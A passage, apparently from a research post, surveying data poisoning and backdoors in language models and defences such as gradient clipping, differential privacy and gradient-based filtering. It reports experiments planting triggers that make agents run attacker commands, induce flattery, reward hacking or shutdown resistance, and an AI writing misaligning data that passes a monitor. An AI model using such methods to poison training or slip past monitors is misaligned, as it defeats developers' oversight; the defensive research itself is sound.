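Gibberish probably produces large gradients, since a random token is hard to predict and its gradient on the output scores is close to the maximum of 2. But the success rate also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples when the backdoor made the model switch to German or comply with harmful requests. Those responses are fluent text, which is much more predictable after the first few words, so poisoning doesn't seem to require extreme gradients.

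### Why clean data doesn't push back

In each layer of a network, a weight's gradient is its input multiplied by an error signal from the output. Suppose one input is active only when the trigger is present. That input is zero in every clean example, so the clean gradient for its weights is also zero, and even a million clean examples would not undo the changes that the poisoned examples made to those weights.

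General values have no such protected set of weights. Suppose 250 of 100,000 answers flatter the user and nothing in the prompts distinguishes them from the rest. The loss is lowest when the model's probability of flattery matches its frequency in the data, which is 0.25%. At that point the two groups' pushes on the score for flattery balance exactly:

250 × 0.9975 = 99,750 × 0.0025 = 249.4

Each poisoned answer now has a gradient 399 times as large as a clean one, yet the model almost never flatters anyone.

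Suppose that all 250 poisoned prompts contain a trigger that appears nowhere else. The loss is lowest when the model flatters every time it sees the trigger, and as it learns to do so, the gradients of the poisoned answers shrink towards zero. In this simple case, the poisoned answers are extreme outliers only when the poisoning fails.

In real networks, the same weights process triggered and ordinary prompts, so training on ordinary prompts can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that when all the poisoned data came at the start of fine-tuning, enough harmless training afterwards nearly removed the backdoor, even though none of the harmless data contained the trigger. Examples that directly oppose the behaviour work much faster. After poisoning GPT-3.5 Turbo with 90 or 180 examples that taught it to answer in German, the researchers trained it on German questions with English answers.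 As few as 50 to 100 of these greatly weakened the backdoor, and with at least 100 its success rate fell below 30%.

*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post about planting opinions in models, reports that success depended on the percentage of poisoned data, not the number of poisoned examples. We would expect this if clean data counteracts changes in general attitudes. However, its comparison is weak evidence. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 and 6,000, but perhaps 2,000 poisoned examples were already more than enough. A better test would keep the 2,000 poisoned examples and add far more clean ones.

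### A small percentage of a large corpus

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor that makes an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. They drew 32 samples for each of about 1,000 test prompts and counted a prompt as a success if any sample contained the attacker's command.

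| Model size | Prompts with at least one success in 32 samples | Successful samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The headline figure of about 92% therefore corresponds to roughly a one-in-two chance on any single attempt. Counting prompts makes sense if an attacker gets many attempts, but the single-sample rate is a better measure of how strongly the model learned the behaviour. For the largest model, the single-sample rate ranged from 37% to 62% across training runs.

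The backdoor survived more than 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples, followed by preference training and reinforcement learning. In the largest model, its success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end. This fits the trigger argument, since later training was unlikely to involve the trigger. It is harder to reconcile with Souly and colleagues' finding that training on harmless data removed a backdoor introduced by fine-tuning. Perhaps a model learns an association more firmly from a large amount of pretraining text, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

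Here, 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts in the finished agent. They ran that test only once, with a weaker trigger, so the figure is rough. Still, 250 documents may be enough only for simple behaviours that researchers measure before further training.

That weaker trigger was a rare string of symbols. Even at the full 0.1%, it produced the command on only 10.5% of prompts, compared with 92.7% for a word that occurs in ordinary file paths. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that rare triggers need little poison, because the test prompts also differed. The prompts with the file path asked for help setting up a computer, where downloading and running something is a plausible response, while the prompts with the rare string asked for unrelated tasks. When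 a trigger is rare, training on clean data doesn't counteract the behaviour, but the model still has to learn to do something that makes little sense in context.

It is hard to see how size alone could have made this poison effective. An average batch of 786,000 tokens contained about 790 poisoned ones. For their gradients to match the rest of the batch in total size, each would have to be about 1,000 times as large as a typical clean token's, and the cap of 2 on the output scores makes that implausible. (Batch clipping was also on throughout.)

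Poisoned tokens could have a much larger effect if their gradients point in the same direction. Suppose every token's gradient has length 1, the clean gradients point in unrelated directions, and a tenth of the poisoned gradients share a direction. Over 1,000 batches, the gradients that share a direction add up to about 79,000, while the clean gradients mostly cancel and leave a total of about 28,000. Real clean text also has many shared directions, so its total would be larger, but those directions need not oppose the backdoor.

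### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that mixing in clean data can sometimes strengthen the effect of poisoned data instead of diluting it. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 970 examples of reward hacking, each with a system prompt asking the model to care only about passing the grading script. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When they replaced 80% of the examples with the original model's own honest answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%.

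The second model was trained on a fifth as much reward hacking for the same number of steps. Under the ordinary prompt its rate was 4.5%, so the clean data had turned the special prompt into a trigger without changing the model's general behaviour. These figures are the highest rates each run reached during training, so they are somewhat less impressive than final results would be.

Clarke and colleagues found a larger effect in an experiment on subliminal learning. They made the poisoned data by instructing a copy of the model to speak German and having it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user named Michael. None of the lists contained any German, and a model trained on them alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the trained model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone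 else in English.

These 5,000 lists are unlikely to be outliers. The same base model generated both the poisoned and the clean lists, so both should be about equally predictable to it. The effect also disappeared when the researchers replaced the AdamW optimiser with plain SGD in a second model. Unlike SGD, AdamW boosts small but consistent gradients, so this too suggests that consistency matters more than size, though SGD might have needed different settings to learn the behaviour.

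Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael), so training can link the German trait to either. Let t be the strength of the link to the task and g the strength of the link to the trigger. Training in effect minimises

n_p × (t + g − 1)² + (a + q × n_c) × t² + c × g²

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists each link. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task takes up most of an example and the trigger is only a name.

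The first term requires the two links to add up to about 1. With only poisoned data, the cheapest solution is to link the trait almost entirely to the task. An ordinary chat contains no list of numbers, so the trait never appears there. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which makes the link to the task expensive, and training shifts the trait to the trigger. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

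g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the model behaves as follows.

| Training data | g in the regression model | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned examples | 0.03 | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned examples | 0.03 | at most 4% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples | 0.76 | 72% |

Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so the close match is not a real test of the formula. The formula does correctly predict that clean data helps less when it resembles the poison less. In the reward-hacking experiment, the misalignment rate was 9.7% with general instructions mixed in and 6.0% with maths problems. But the formula doesn't explain why a smaller model, Gemma, learned the German trait from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data.

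The regression also implies that an example's gradient size depends on the rest of the dataset. At the end of training, the remaining error on a poisoned example, 1 − t − g, is about 0.01 when the poison is alone and 0.23 in the mixture. Since the gradient is proportional to the error, adding the clean data makes the example's gradient about 24 times as large. If poisoned examples do have large gradients, the clean data may be part of the reason. The paper's main results don't include gradient norms, so this remains a prediction.

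This is a serious problem for any method that scores examples one at a time. A developer who fine-tuned a model on the suspicious lists alone would see no German and might declare them safe. Removing examples doesn't show how much each group contributed either. In the regression, removing the poisoned examples lowers g from 0.76 to 0, while removing the clean ones lowers it to 0.03. Each group appears responsible for nearly the whole effect, and the two contributions add up to about 1.5, about twice the actual effect.

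The result also affects how to interpret the near-constant number of poisoned examples. In their Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues always included one refused harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned example. Those refusals provide the kind of contrast that Clarke and colleagues found so effective. Souly and colleagues mainly varied the amount of unrelated data, so their finding that clean data hardly matters may not apply to clean data that closely resembles the poison.

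### Poisoned preference data

The outlier view has more theoretical support in preference training, because DPO gives extra weight to pairs that contradict what the model has learned. Attacks on DPO have worked with as little as 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, whereas backdoors in PPO-based training have needed at least 4%. Similarly, Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to create a backdoor that worked on every harmful request.

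The weighting could be one reason for this gap. Another is that DPO trains the model directly on the poisoned pairs, while PPO-based training first uses them to train a reward model. The bad behaviour is then reinforced only if the main model happens to produce it and the reward model rewards it.

The extra weight is also limited. Every pair starts at half the maximum weight, so a poisoned pair's weight can at most double. If the pair contains a trigger, its weight falls as the model learns the backdoor. If it has no trigger, its weight stays high because the correct pairs counteract it and the attack fails.

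Preference data can also change a model through many weak signals. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which preference pairs that each correlated only slightly with a trait had a large combined effect. No single pair in such a dataset would need to be an outlier.

### Looking for poison by its gradients

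The obvious test of the outlier view is to record the gradient norm of every poisoned and clean example throughout training. No published study seems to do this for a learned value such as honesty or refusal. Measuring gradient norms only in the finished model could miss the cause, because gradients shrink as a model learns, as they did for the mislabelled zeros that Hammoudeh and Lowd planted.

The best evidence that small amounts of poisoned data work by being outliers comes from an experiment with harmless data. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned many popular models on only the 100 most unusual examples in a benign dataset, and the models produced much more harmful content. Common defences failed to prevent this. But an attacker's examples are normally mixed with clean data, which could weaken their effect.

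Gradient-based detectors can work well without relying on gradient size. *GradSentry* (2026) treats an example's gradient as a table of numbers and measures how evenly its strength is spread across directions. In its experiments, poisoned examples had more evenly spread gradients than clean ones. Even against attackers who knew how the detector worked, it found every poisoned example in three question-answering datasets, and retraining on the remaining data reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero.

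The detector raised almost no false alarms on two of the datasets. On the third, its F1 score (which combines the share of poison found with the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned) was about 72%. Since it found all the poison, about 43% of the examples it flagged were clean. Some of these clean examples may have been especially useful, because Li and colleagues found that the best instruction data also had gradients spread over many directions. But they measured different layers, so the overlap between the flagged examples and the best data may be small.

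These backdoors also had a fixed trigger and a fixed output, which should leave a more regular pattern in the gradients than a change in values would. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) looks for anomalies in both gradients and attention, but in an even narrower case, where a text classifier gives a chosen label whenever the trigger appears. The DPO attacks that needed only 0.5% of the preference pairs also evaded existing anomaly detectors.

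Searching for what the poisoned examples have in common may be more promising than searching for unusual examples. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) studied poison whose signal is subtle and spread across the dataset. Its gradient-based method, GradDiff, could identify the planted trait without requiring researchers to know in advance what to look for.

### Data that passes screening

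Developers also screen training data by having a model read it, but this too can miss harmful examples. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude write training data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts against the monitor.

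Ye and colleagues tested how well people can predict such effects. They used automated search to create 6,575 small datasets that read like ordinary instruction data but taught a model one of eight unexpected behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read examples from 64 datasets identified the behaviour correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier model was right 86% of the time, so the text contained clues that most people missed.

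Such data can also arise by accident. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic discovered only after releasing the model that the data had made it more dishonest.

None of this shows whether the harmful examples had large gradients, since a model can assign low probability to text that looks ordinary to a reader. But in the datasets from Ye and colleagues, about 150 similar examples usually made up the entire fine-tuning set. With no clean data to counteract their effect, they could change a model's general behaviour without a trigger, even if no single example stood out.

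## Whether clipping gradients limits outliers and poison

Screening works badly when harmful examples look ordinary. Gradient clipping might help because it limits how far training data can move a model, and nobody has to identify the harmful examples first. However, nearly all developers clip the gradient of a whole batch, which does little to limit any single example. Clipping each example's gradient limits a lone outlier but not a group of examples that push the model in the same direction, and most known poison seems to work through such groups.

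### Clipping a batch or an example

Let C be the largest norm that a developer allows. For a batch of B examples with gradients g₁ to g_B and average gradient ḡ, the two methods replace ḡ with

batch clipping: ḡ × min(1, C / ‖ḡ‖)
per-example clipping: (1/B) × Σ gᵢ × min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖)

Batch clipping shortens the average without changing its direction. Per-example clipping shortens only the gradients that exceed the limit, so it can change the direction of the average. (The ratio clipping in GRPO is a separate operation that drops individual tokens.)

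Developers use batch clipping to keep training stable. He, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Complexity of normalized stochastic first-order methods with momentum under heavy-tailed noise* that plain SGD can diverge when its gradient noise has infinite variance. Yu and colleagues cite a proof that clipping fixes Adam's poor convergence under heavy-tailed noise. Neither result concerns which examples determine what the model learns.

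Suppose a batch of 16 has fifteen gradients of norm 1 that point in the same direction, and one of norm 20 at right angles to them. The fifteen sum to a vector of length 15, and adding the outlier gives a total of length 25. The average has length 25/16, or about 1.56, so clipping the average to a maximum norm of 1 shortens it.

| Method | Average push in the shared direction | Average push in the outlier's direction |
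|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| Batch clipping at 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Per-example clipping at 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

With batch clipping, the outlier still outweighs the ordinary examples 20 to 15, and the ordinary examples' contribution to that step shrinks by more than a third. Per-example clipping reduces the ratio to 1 to 15.

Batch clipping is more useful over a whole run. An outlier with a norm of 2,000 would push its batch's average by 125. If the other 99 batches contain only ordinary examples and push by 1 each, then without clipping the outlier outweighs the rest of the run by 125 to 99. With batch clipping, its batch can push by at most 1. This helps only if outliers are rare, because if every batch contained one, the outliers would dominate every step, whatever the limit.

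The effect of clipping also depends on the limit. He, Lu and colleagues report that developers of deep networks typically set low limits, and that clipping then often gives every batch's gradient the same length. A very low limit on each example similarly gives every example's gradient the same length, so an example's effect on a value depends only on the direction of its gradient.

Suppose a batch has twelve ordinary examples and four planted ones, all with gradients of norm 1. The ordinary gradients all point in one direction and the planted ones in another at right angles to it, so the two groups contribute 12 and 4 to the summed gradient. Per-example clipping at 1 changes nothing, because no gradient exceeds the limit. Clipping at 0.5 halves the contributions to 6 and 2. In both cases, the planted examples contribute a third as much as the ordinary ones. An attacker who can't increase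 the influence of one example can add more of them, and a few hundred documents have been enough for simple backdoors.

### The guarantee from differential privacy

Per-example clipping comes from privacy research. In a batch of B examples, clipping each gradient to a maximum norm of C stops any one example from changing the average gradient by more than C/B. This bound doesn't limit the example's effect on the finished model, because a small early change in the weights alters the gradients of every later example.

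DP-SGD (differentially private SGD) solves this by also adding random noise to the clipped gradients at every step. The noise is large enough to hide the difference that any one example could make. If datasets D and D′ differ in a single example, then for any property that the trained model might have,

P(property after training on D′) ≤ e^ε × P(property after training on D) + δ

Here ε sets the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values giving more protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure.

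Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, showed that differential privacy also limits poisoning. Changing one training example can raise the probability of a given outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, ignoring δ. An attacker who changes k examples can therefore raise it by a factor of at most e^(kε).

This bound weakens quickly as the number of poisoned examples grows. Suppose training on clean data has a 0.1% chance of producing a dishonest model, and ε is 1. One poisoned example can raise that chance to at most 0.27%, and five can raise it to at most 15%. With seven, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. At ε = 8, the bound exceeds 100% with just one poisoned example.

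In practice, the protection can be stronger than the bound guarantees. Ma and colleagues attacked two simpler kinds of private training, which add noise to the training objective or to the finished weights. Their attacks worked when enough examples were poisoned, but did less damage than the theory allows. A better attack might close that gap, so these results don't prove that the training is safe.

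### Tests against planted data

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) proposed DP-SGD as a general defence because the gradients of poisoned images tended to be larger than those of clean images and to point in different directions. In one experiment, a small network learned from poisoned images to label any image with a white square in the corner as a coat. The poisoned gradients were much larger at first, but the difference faded as the network learned the association, so a defence that relies on gradient size has to act early.

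They then trained a simple classifier on pictures of clothing, adding up to 40 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. At the highest level, randomly flipped labels reduced accuracy by 2.8%, and clipping cut that drop to 1.1%. A stronger attack, which they consider unrealistic, reduced accuracy by 17.8%. Clipping did not help against this attack, and a tight clipping limit increased the drop to 21.7%. Adding noise as well as clipping gave no further benefit against either attack. For attacks that aim to misclassify one chosen image, DP-SGD, which combines clipping and noise, stopped those that used a single poisoned example and increased the number of poisoned examples the others needed.

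Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, ran a similar test on a language model. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights to judge whether short texts were positive or negative, and planted a backdoor meant to make it give a chosen answer whenever the text contained "cf". The table shows how often the trigger worked.

| Poisoned examples out of 67,349 | Ordinary training | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
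|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD nearly eliminated the backdoor when there were 67 poisoned examples but was useless when there were 3,367. According to Waheed and colleagues, clipping and noise can suppress 67 examples because they are a small set of outliers, but 3,367 form a group with a shared gradient direction, which limiting each example's gradient doesn't restrict. Their explanation is much like the two worked batches above, but it remains an interpretation because they didn't measure the gradients.

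The formal guarantee is far too weak to explain the success at 67 examples, but slower learning might explain it. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) compared clipping with and without noise on the same task, using RoBERTa, an older language model. The noise slowed learning at every clipping limit tested, although the gap narrowed later in training. A model that learns slowly may not have learned a pattern that appears in only one example in 1,000. Longer training, and a comparison with clipping alone, would show whether the defence blocks the backdoor or only delays it.

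ONION, a much simpler defence, did better against large amounts of poison. It deletes words that a language model rates as out of place, and it kept the backdoor's success rate near 8% at every level of poisoning from 67 to 3,367 examples. It worked because it deleted the trigger, so it would be little use against poison without a conspicuous trigger.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, separated the effect of clipping from the effect of noise. They put email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning set, repeated each one between 1 and 50 times, and checked whether the trained model reproduced them. Copies of a record have nearly the same gradient, so they act much like the four planted examples above.

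| Model | Copies of each record | Reproduced without clipping | Reproduced with per-example clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20 | 94.7% | 38.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 88.1% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 61.7% | 83.3% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 50 | 45.8% | about 45% |

Clipping delayed memorisation in the first two models but did not prevent it. With 50 copies, the clipped Llama model reproduced every record. Clipping made memorisation worse in Gemma 3, possibly because it also shrinks competing gradients and the optimiser (AdamW) then scales up whatever remains, but this explanation is a guess.

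With noise added at ε = 5, none of the four models reproduced any record in 9,600 attempts. This may be partly because the models learned much less overall. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy fell from 81% with clipping alone to 47% with noise, and VaultGemma's fell from 64% to 32%, about the same as guessing among three answers. Memorising a phone number is also very different from acquiring a value, so the experiment is better evidence about repetition than about honesty or refusal.

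### Wrong labels and improbable tokens

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* that clipping does not in general protect against wrong labels, even though these often produce large gradients. They studied a simple linear classifier trained on one example at a time, so that batch clipping and per-example clipping are the same. Clipping then acts like a loss that grows linearly once an example is sufficiently wrong. A mislabelled example therefore keeps contributing a gradient at the clipping limit, however strongly the other data contradict it. For some datasets, randomly flipping labels makes the best classifier under this loss no better than guessing, though Menon and colleagues note that real data are unlikely to be this bad.

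Their alternative changes the loss. The gradient of −log p, where p is the probability of the given label, equals −(1/p) × ∇p. The factor 1/p becomes enormous when the model considers the label very unlikely, so they cap it at a constant τ:

gradient = −min(1/p, τ) × ∇p

For a language model, the label is the correct token, and p is the probability the model gives it. The gradient on the output scores has size 2(1 − p) under the ordinary loss. Under the modified loss, it has size 2τp(1 − p) once p falls below 1/τ. With τ = 10, the modified loss reduces the gradient from 1.98 to 0.198 at a probability of 0.01, and from about 2 to 0.002 at a probability of 0.0001. An example therefore loses nearly all its influence when the model gives its token a very low probability, which doesn't happen with clipping.

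Menon and colleagues tested this on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100, after randomly replacing some labels. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images. Setting τ to 1 removes the 1/p factor, which is equivalent to weighting each example's gradient by its probability.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean labels | CIFAR-10, 40% corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean labels | CIFAR-100, 40% corrupted |
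|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 92.4% | 61.4% | 66.6% | 29.9% |
| Ordinary loss with batch clipping | 88.3% | 56.7% | 28.8% | 14.7% |
| Loss with a cap on 1/p | 91.6% | 83.6% | 66.2% | 44.4% |
| Weighted by probability | 91.3% | 83.8% | 12.1% | 5.7% |

The capped loss was far more robust to wrong labels and barely reduced accuracy on clean data. Batch clipping did worse than no clipping in all four columns, but the limit of 0.1 was so strict that it greatly reduced accuracy even with clean labels. A looser limit might have done less harm. The experiments didn't include per-example clipping.

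Weighting by probability failed badly on CIFAR-100. The model starts by giving each of the 100 possible labels a low probability, so at first almost every correct label looks like an error. Diao and colleagues' language models had a milder version of this problem when trained on maths, while Liu and colleagues had better results from ignoring improbable tokens. These methods help when improbable tokens mostly reflect arbitrary wording, but do harm when those tokens contain what the model needs to learn. None of these tests measured a model's learned values.

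### Preference pairs that contradict the model

The same cap could be applied to DPO, because σ(m) is the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice. The weight on a pair would change from σ(−m) to

min(1/σ(m), τ) × σ(m) × σ(−m)

In the earlier case, where the model has a margin of 4 in favour of honest answers, setting τ = 2 lowers a mislabelled pair's weight from 0.98 to 0.035 and leaves a correct pair's weight at 0.018. The mislabelled pair then counts about twice as much as a correct one, instead of 55 times as much.

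Under ordinary DPO, 18 mislabelled pairs in 1,000 were enough to stop the margin from growing past 4. Under the capped loss, their total weight could never exceed about 4% of the total weight of the 982 correct pairs, so the margin would keep growing. This calculation assumes that all the pairs teach the same preference, and it can't replace training a model and testing its honesty.

In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) aimed to protect annotators' privacy, but they also measured how random label errors affect DPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs that people had ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness. One baseline hides each annotator's choice by flipping 27% of the labels. Their own method, PrivDPO, keeps the labels but multiplies each pair's loss by a random factor that averages 1. They also tried DP-SGD.

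| Training | Average margin on test pairs | Test pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.393 | 64.8% |
| PrivDPO, ε = 1 | 0.316 | 63.6% |
| DPO with 27% of labels flipped | 0.109 | 60.3% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 16 | 0.01 | 55% |

Flipping more than a quarter of the labels cut the margin by 72% but lowered ranking accuracy by less than five points. This fits the earlier argument that mislabelled pairs weaken a preference well before they reverse it.

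DP-SGD almost erased the preference, even with a very weak privacy guarantee, and changing the clipping limit between 0.1 and 100 made no clear difference. The noise grows in proportion to the limit, so raising the limit doesn't let more of the signal through. Larger batches might have helped, because they spread the same noise over more examples.

PrivDPO did much better because it protects only the choice between two answers, not their text. By the reasoning in Ma and colleagues' proof, it should also limit what an attacker can achieve by flipping a few labels. It offers no such protection against an attacker who writes new answers. Jiang and colleagues did not test it against poison.

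### What happens to rare but legitimate examples

A method that limits outliers will also limit unusual examples that developers want the model to learn from. In the earlier example with 250 flattering answers out of 100,000, training settled on a flattery rate of 0.25% only because each of the 250 had a very large gradient. Suppose per-example clipping limits the gradient on the score for flattery to 0.1. The two groups now balance when

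250 × 0.1 = 99,750 × p

which gives p = 0.025%, a tenth of the previous rate. That is good protection if the 250 answers are poison. But if they express the preferences of a small minority of users, the model now gives their preferred answer a tenth as often as the data would justify.

The capped preference loss has the same drawback. If the 18 unusual pairs in 1,000 are sincere disagreements, ordinary DPO gives their choice a probability of 1.8%, matching their share of the data. The capped loss pushes that probability towards zero, as it would if the pairs were mistakes, because mistakes and minority views can't be distinguished by gradient size.

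Clipping can weaken training on unusual safety cases for a different reason. Suppose ten examples show a model how to respond to a rare medical emergency that it currently handles badly, and each has a gradient of norm 10. Clipping each gradient to norm 1 reduces the norm of their sum from as much as 100 to at most 10. If no other examples have opposing gradients, longer training can make up the difference. Developers can also add ten copies of each example, but only if they know which examples need it. An attacker can copy poisoned examples just as easily.

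Protecting a model from outliers can make it easier to poison. Waheed and colleagues cite work on simpler models in which private training increased the damage from poison, because the privacy protection and the poison both reduced accuracy on the same records. The language-model experiments described here report average scores, which could hide losses on rare cases.

### Memory and computing time

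Per-example clipping requires the complete gradient of each example, but software for training large models usually splits gradients across many processors and never assembles a single example's gradient in full. When Jiang and colleagues applied DP-SGD to their 3-billion-weight model, every processor had to hold the full model and its gradients, which took more than 80 gigabytes per processor. Training took six times as long as ordinary DPO, and larger models ran out of memory. For a model with over 30 billion weights, the gradient of a single preference pair takes up more than 100 gigabytes.

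LoRA greatly reduces the memory needed to clip each example's gradient, because only the small added matrices have gradients. If those matrices have 10 million weights stored at four bytes each, an example's gradient takes 40 megabytes. Both Waheed and colleagues and Noor and colleagues used LoRA. Losses that cap an example's weight add even less overhead, since they use only probabilities that the training program already calculates.

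### The missing test on values

No published study seems to have tested whether per-example clipping reduces emergent misalignment or changes any other measure of a model's values. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) looks at other defenses that a company could apply during fine-tuning, such as mixing in general safety data.

The closest evidence comes from shrinking every update instead of only the largest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on bad data learn the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. Reducing the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of GPT-4o's misalignment and kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. This suggests that the total amount of training matters a lot, but it doesn't show whether outliers have a disproportionate effect.

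Tightly clipping each example's gradient can slow training as a whole, so a clipped model might be less misaligned simply because it has learned less. A fair test would adjust the learning rate until the clipped and unclipped models performed equally well on the narrow task, and then compare their misalignment.

I expect clipping would make little difference on the bad-advice datasets that Paulo and colleagues used, where gradient size did not seem to be the main factor. Preference data with some wrong labels would be more promising to test, because the mislabelled pairs gain weight as the model learns. A researcher could train on such data with and without a limit on each pair's gradient, then measure the model's honesty, its flattery, and how it treats uncommon but legitimate preferences.

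## Whether filtering data by gradient protects values

A gradient filter removes examples before training if their gradients resemble those of unwanted answers, whereas clipping keeps every example and limits how much each can change the model. These filters have made fine-tuned models somewhat better at refusing harmful requests, even when the training data looked harmless, but they had to remove a large share of the data. When the bad examples are easy to recognise, having a model read the data works better. Changing the answers in the selected examples often has a larger effect than deleting them.

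### Building SafeTulu

In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues released SafeTulu, a filtered version of Tulu 3. Tulu 3 has 939,343 examples for supervised fine-tuning, very few of them openly harmful. They aimed to find the examples that make a model more willing to help with harmful requests.

Storing a million full gradients is impractical, so they compressed each one. The gradient of one layer is a large table of numbers. They used fixed random projections to shrink each table to 32 rows and 32 columns, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. They then replaced each small table with two lists of 32 numbers, u and v, chosen so that uᵢ × vⱼ approximates the entry in row i and column j. This leaves 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

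The lists also make comparisons cheap. Multiplying two such tables entry by entry and adding up the results gives (u · u′) × (v · v′), so the program never has to rebuild the tables. The similarity between a training example z and a target answer t is

similarity(z, t) = Σ over layers of (u_z · u_t) × (v_z · v_t)

Reddy and colleagues left out the curvature term because they needed only a ranking. They also computed gradients for only the last four blocks of the network, which saved most of the remaining time. Processing the whole dataset took 61 minutes on eight GPUs. Rosser and Lee's EK-FAC run took about two hours for 25,000 examples on eight newer GPUs, though their model was more than ten times as large.

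The target answers were 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. Reddy and colleagues clustered these responses by gradient similarity and scored each training example by its average similarity to the closest cluster. They removed the highest-scoring 20%, about 188,000 examples, and fine-tuned four models on the rest.

They compared this with removing a random 20%, the 20% that a judge model rated least safe, or 20% chosen with the scoring rule of He and colleagues. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests under a standard attack, averaged over three training runs.

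| Model | No filter | Random | Judge | He and colleagues | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

Compliance under a second type of attack also fell, by 3 to 7 points. The models trained on SafeTulu refused harmless requests about as often as those trained on the full dataset, and did about as well on tests of maths, coding and medical knowledge. The filter therefore didn't reduce compliance by making the models refuse more harmless requests or become less capable.

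These are useful improvements, but the small models still complied with 30–41% of the requests. The results also provide little evidence about outliers, because 188,000 examples are far more than a few extreme cases.

### How much to remove

Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smaller Llama model with different amounts of data removed.

| Share of data removed | Compliance, gradient filter | Compliance, judge |
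|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 35.0% | 36.3% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 35.0% |
| 20% | 30.3% | 39.0% |
| 40% | 39.0% | 43.0% |

Removing the top tenth of the ranking lowered compliance by 4.3 points, and removing the next tenth lowered it by another 3.4. If a few examples at the top had caused most of the harm, removing the second tenth should have had very little effect. The benefit seems to come from the whole top fifth, although each figure has an error of one or two points.

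The judge's poor result at 20% is probably misleading. The judge gave each example a whole-number score from 0 to 5, and when the cutoff fell among examples with the same score, the ones to remove were chosen at random. It removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven quite different subsets, including maths, coding and science. Because these rates are so similar, nearly all the examples in those subsets probably had the same score, and the choice of which to remove was probably random.

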